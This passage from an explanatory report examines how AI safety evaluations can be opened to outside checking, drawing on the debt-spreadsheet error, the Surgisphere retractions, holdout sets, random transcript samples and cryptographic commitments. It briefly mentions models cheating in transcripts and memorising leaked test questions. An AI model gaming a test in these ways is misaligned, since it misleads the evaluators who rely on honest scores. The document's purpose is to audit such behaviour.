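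(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1

Without New Zealand, the average of the other six would have been 1.2%.

In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) thanked their critics and accepted the formula error, but disputed much of the other criticism. They noted that their published medians had been close to the averages the critics preferred. When they added the missing years for New Zealand, their own average rose to either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical sources they used for that country. Economists can still argue about whether high debt slows growth, but outsiders could not have known how much the headline figure depended on the New Zealand data until the working file became available, about three years after publication.

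### A database nobody could open

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid-19 patients, and the World Health Organization briefly paused its trial of the drug. The study used hospital records from the company Surgisphere, whose founder was one of the four authors. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for an independent check of the analysis, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

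The other three authors commissioned a review. In their retraction notice, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) say that Surgisphere would not send the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit. The company said that doing so would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper two weeks after publication. At about the same time, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data. In its retraction notice, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) say that some of the paper's authors had never had access to the raw data.

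A refusal doesn't prove that data are false, and hospital records are confidential. But readers learned only that nobody could vouch for Surgisphere's data, whereas with the debt paper they could see each mistake and its size.

Larkfield could end up in the same position unintentionally. If its contracts with customers and test-question suppliers don't let an outside reviewer see their material, it may truthfully say after a scandal that it isn't free to share it. It should put that permission in the contracts before the test. It should also make sure whoever signs the system card has been able to look at the raw results.

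### Promises to share on request

For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 papers from medical and biological journals whose authors had said they were willing to share it. Only 122 authors (6.8%) did, and most of the rest never replied. Authors who had promised to share their data were no more likely to do so than authors who hadn't.

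Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, combined 105 studies covering more than 2 million medical papers. For papers published since 2016, they estimate that 8% declared their data public, but 2% had data that anyone could obtain. Fewer than 0.5% shared their code. Private requests for data succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time, depending on the study.

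Hamilton and colleagues also needed data from the researchers behind these studies of sharing. Of the 110 datasets they wanted, 70 were already public. They obtained only 20 of the other 40, and in five cases the owners couldn't find the data. Even people who study data sharing lose their files, so an AI company in the middle of a launch probably will too. Larkfield should therefore deposit its records with a third party on the day it publishes a result, even if nobody is allowed to open them yet.

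### What a checker needs

To check an AI evaluation properly, an outsider needs six kinds of record:

| Record | What a checker could find | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and correct answers | Ambiguous questions and wrong answers | Contamination; dangerous knowledge |
| Scoring code | Bugs such as Larkfield's cut-off | Developers may tune a model to suit it |
| Settings, including the model version, instructions, tools and time limits | Weak elicitation | Trade secrets; ways round safeguards |
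| Full transcripts | Cheating, broken tools, good answers marked wrong | Everything above, plus personal data |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | Runs that staff dropped because of their results | Usually slight |
| A list of all runs and their scores | A best result picked from several attempts | Usually slight |

The website files in the debt case were like a list of tasks without the settings, exclusions or scoring code. A company that publishes only its questions may look open even though readers can't find most errors. Publishing the last two records would help readers detect any selective reporting and endanger almost nobody, so Larkfield has little excuse for keeping them private.

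Publishing everything would soon ruin many tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, an early sign of the problem. They also point out that AI tests leak more easily than school exams, since students forget most of the questions. An evaluator can spoil a secret test just by using it, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives the full text of every question an outsider asks and may keep a log that later ends up in training data.

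Publishing some records could also harm people. HELM, an unusually open set of benchmarks from Stanford University, withholds some of its medical test items to protect patients. Larkfield's virus test raises a worse problem, because a transcript in which the model succeeds contains a correct answer to a question about dangerous viruses.

### Showing part of the evidence

Between full release and secrecy there are several ways to let people check a test, and each leaves them something to take on trust.

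With a holdout set, the evaluator gives the developer some of the questions and keeps the others back. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has seen, it may have memorised them. Epoch AI's set of 50 FrontierMath problems is a partial version, in which OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions. A small holdout set can catch only gross memorisation. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% on both 250 known questions and 50 hidden ones. By chance alone, the two scores could differ by up to

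1.96 × √(0.25 / 250 + 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percentage points, 95% of the time. Increasing the hidden set to 250 would reduce that to about 9 points. Readers also have to trust the evaluator to keep the hidden questions away from the developer and to replace them once they have gone through the developer's servers.

Truong and colleagues recommend a hybrid benchmark that keeps its questions private but makes its design public, so outsiders can read what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST similarly tests face recognition software on images that the software's makers never see, and publishes detailed results, including differences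 between demographic groups.

Secrecy works less well when the evaluator has a commercial interest in the results. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to AI developers, so its clients' models could benefit if that data resembles the tests. Readers of any hybrid benchmark have to trust that the hidden questions match the published design. Defenders of full openness object that secrecy can hide bias and favours insiders, and they would rather keep adding new questions. Some people think instead that models memorise so much that secrecy matters more than letting others repeat the test.

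Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to publish scoring rules. They class the rule for marking an answer as content, which they want kept private, but elsewhere they list scoring methods among the things to publish. Their case for secrecy rests partly on economic models in which people game a test less when they don't know exactly how it awards marks. But a secret marking rule would have kept Larkfield's bug hidden. For a safety test, it makes more sense to publish the scoring program and keep only the answers private.

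A secure room suits material that should never leave the building. Reviewers read the transcripts on a locked computer and take away only their notes, which the company may check for dangerous details but not for criticism. This might have answered Surgisphere's objection to sending its data elsewhere. However, the public has to rely on the reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers can't be sure the company has shown them everything.

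Random samples take less of a reviewer's time. Larkfield's grading program had wrongly rejected at least 74 of 200 answers, enough to lower the score from 58% to 21%. A reviewer who read just ten randomly chosen answers would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one of those errors. Rare problems are much harder to find. If two transcripts in 2,000 show a model cheating, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including either. A sample is worthless if the company picks it or can quietly remove transcripts first, so the company has to finalize the full list of transcripts before anyone draws from it.

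Delayed release means keeping test material secret while it is in use, then publishing all of it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called PeerBench, in which independent testers write secret questions, use them for a round of about a month, then retire and publish them. Only models released before the testers wrote the questions can take part. Readers still have to trust each score until the round ends, and the testers need a constant supply of good new questions, which Wohnig and colleagues admit are hard to write. The method doesn't suit dangerous questions about viruses, because publishing them would be just as dangerous a month later.

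### Sealing a test with a fingerprint

Several of these designs rely on a company not to change its files before a reviewer sees them. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to recover the file from it.

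Larkfield could use one like this:

1. Staff put the questions, answers, scoring program and test plan in a single file.
2. They add a long random string. Without it, someone who suspected what a short or predictable file said could fingerprint their own guess and see whether it matched.
3. They calculate the fingerprint and publish it, with the date, in a registry that Larkfield can't edit.
4. They run the test.
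5. They give the original file, including the random string, to a checker.
6. The checker calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the published one.

If the file's fingerprint matches the published one, Larkfield had that exact file on the day it published the fingerprint and hasn't altered it since. The public never has to see a question. But a checker needs the whole file to confirm the match, so if Larkfield wants to reveal ten questions and keep the other 190 secret, it should publish a separate fingerprint for each question.

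PeerBench applies the same idea to the results. Testers publish fingerprints of the questions and scoring rules before the test, and of the models' answers afterwards. Some of the questions are then selected using random numbers from a public source, which the testers can't predict. The testers reveal these questions with the models' answers, and other testers check the fingerprints and rerun the questions. At the end of the round, everyone can check the rest.

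A fingerprint can't show that the test was good, because Larkfield could have sealed its faulty grading program. It also can't show that the company reported every run, because Tarnside could have sealed a sound plan and still hidden five of its six scores. A company could also seal several plans and open only the most convenient one, so the registry has to list every fingerprint.

Staff could even invent transcripts and seal those. Larkfield can make this harder by having its computers fingerprint each transcript as soon as a run ends, but whoever controls the computers could still interfere. Rerunning the questions may expose a fake, but a model can give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch should be investigated but doesn't prove fraud.

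A fingerprint also can't show whether someone passed the questions to the people training a model. Wohnig and colleagues say their protection against this holds only "if the validator behaves honestly" (a validator is one of the testers). PeerBench therefore makes testers put down a deposit, which they lose for misconduct, and gives more weight to those with good reputations. Its designers still have to work out a scoring system that resists collusion.

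### Does openness raise trust?

Openness can help find errors even if the public never notices it. For example, it took only three economists with a spreadsheet to correct a figure that politicians had quoted for years. Raising public trust is harder, because many people have to hear about the openness, understand it and care.

In a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said that whether scientists make their data and methods available matters when deciding whether to believe a finding, and 55% said the same of peer review. Experimental results are less consistent. The experiments concern scientific research, mostly psychology, so they apply to AI evaluations only by analogy.

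The clearest positive result comes from three preregistered experiments by Song, Markowitz and Taylor (2022). The review *The societal impact of Open Science* reports that both members of the American public and academics rated researchers who followed open practices, and their studies, as more credible and trustworthy than others.

Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) found more mixed results in Germany. Most of the 504 people they surveyed said open practices were important and increased their trust. But when 588 others read invented study summaries, some of which mentioned open practices, the effects on trust were inconsistent. The researchers also found no evidence that openness reduced the distrust people feel when a company pays for research. This is discouraging for AI companies, which pay for most of their own safety tests.

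One explanation is that readers don't know what the practices are for. ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science* concludes from the German study that openness can raise trust if someone explains it. A later Austrian study, presented at the SIPS (2025) conference, tested this on a representative sample of 276 people. Even when participants were first given a short introduction to open science, open practices did not raise their trust.

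*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, published by Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues in October 2026, reports experiments on related signs of quality. About 90 people in each of four groups read about invented court cases and a relevant piece of research. Both people with doctorates and laypeople found the research more reliable when it had about 1,000 participants instead of about ten, but not when it was preregistered. None of the signs changed their judgement of whether the suspect was guilty. The experiments didn't test open data, but the results suggest that a Larkfield press release would impress more people by giving the number of questions than by mentioning a sealed plan or an archive of transcripts.

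The findings may differ partly because the studies compared openness with different things. Song and colleagues compared open researchers with researchers who weren't open, whereas Wiechert and colleagues compared preregistration with no information about it. People may punish a visible refusal more than they reward openness. In the first experiment by Altenmüller and colleagues, readers rated the credibility of a psychologist's future research at about 2.9 out of 6 when he refused to adopt reforms such as open data, and 4.2 when he agreed. Whether he promised to adopt "some" of the reforms or "many" made no difference.

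So a company might gain most of the available trust by releasing a few harmless files with a lot of publicity. Badges carry a similar risk. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) reports that badges for open practices affected trust, though Wiechert and colleagues note that the effect was weaker for the general public than for students and academics. A reader who trusts a badge usually hasn't opened the data, and perhaps nobody else has either. Larkfield should judge a release by whether a competent stranger could have used it to find the cut-off, and treat any gain in trust as a bonus.

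### Hostile readers

Some of the people who ask for Larkfield's records will want to embarrass it. The debt dispute shows how this can feel to the people being criticized. *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (Rogoff, 2013) accused the critics of "misrepresentation, selective omission, and failure to cite the literature", including Rogoff's own later work. The critics had also made debatable choices. They counted every year equally, which treats Britain's 19 years of high debt as 19 separate pieces of evidence, though one year's growth is related to the next. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge that this could justify giving a long run of years less weight, but say that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument.

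The spreadsheet could therefore produce quite different averages, and someone who wanted a particular answer could look for the choices that led to it. The best defence is to publish the alternatives first. If Larkfield reports its score under several reasonable marking rules, a critic who quotes only the worst score reveals nothing new, and anyone can look up the others. Critics should also publish their code and choices. Herndon and colleagues showed the effect of each step separately, so readers could agree that the formula was wrong and still argue about the weighting.

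The easiest way to mislead people with transcripts is to quote one alarming answer out of thousands. Larkfield can reply with the number of similar answers, the total number of runs and, if it is safe to publish, a link to the full exchange. It should prepare those counts before the release, along with a list of known oddities such as crashed runs and broken tasks, because a strange transcript is less newsworthy if the company has already explained it.

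Records of failure can help persuade a sceptic. Behavioral Scientist's *Opening up Science—to Skeptics* describes how researchers answered someone who thought that scientists "can find anything you want" by going through the records of two school experiments with them. One experiment was useless because pupils in the comparison group had seen the other group's materials, and the researchers explained why they were discarding it. The other had followed the same open procedures and worked. This is a single anecdote, and the sceptic had the researchers' full attention, but the approach would suit evaluators who have to explain why they discarded some runs.

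When a hostile critic is right, Larkfield should say so quickly and separately from anything it disputes. Reinhart and Rogoff published their erratum within three weeks, and readers could see which point they conceded. Refusing to deal with hostile people usually makes matters worse. The climate scientists at East Anglia were reluctant to release data, and their reluctance became a scandal of its own.

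A critic who wants to discredit Larkfield poses a different problem from a criminal who wants the virus answers, though the company may benefit from treating them alike. Larkfield should decide who can enter the secure room using rules published in advance, covering expertise, identity checks and the handling of dangerous material. Anyone who meets them should get in, even if they have spent the past year calling the company dishonest. If Larkfield turns anyone away, it should give the reason in writing and let someone outside the company hear an appeal.
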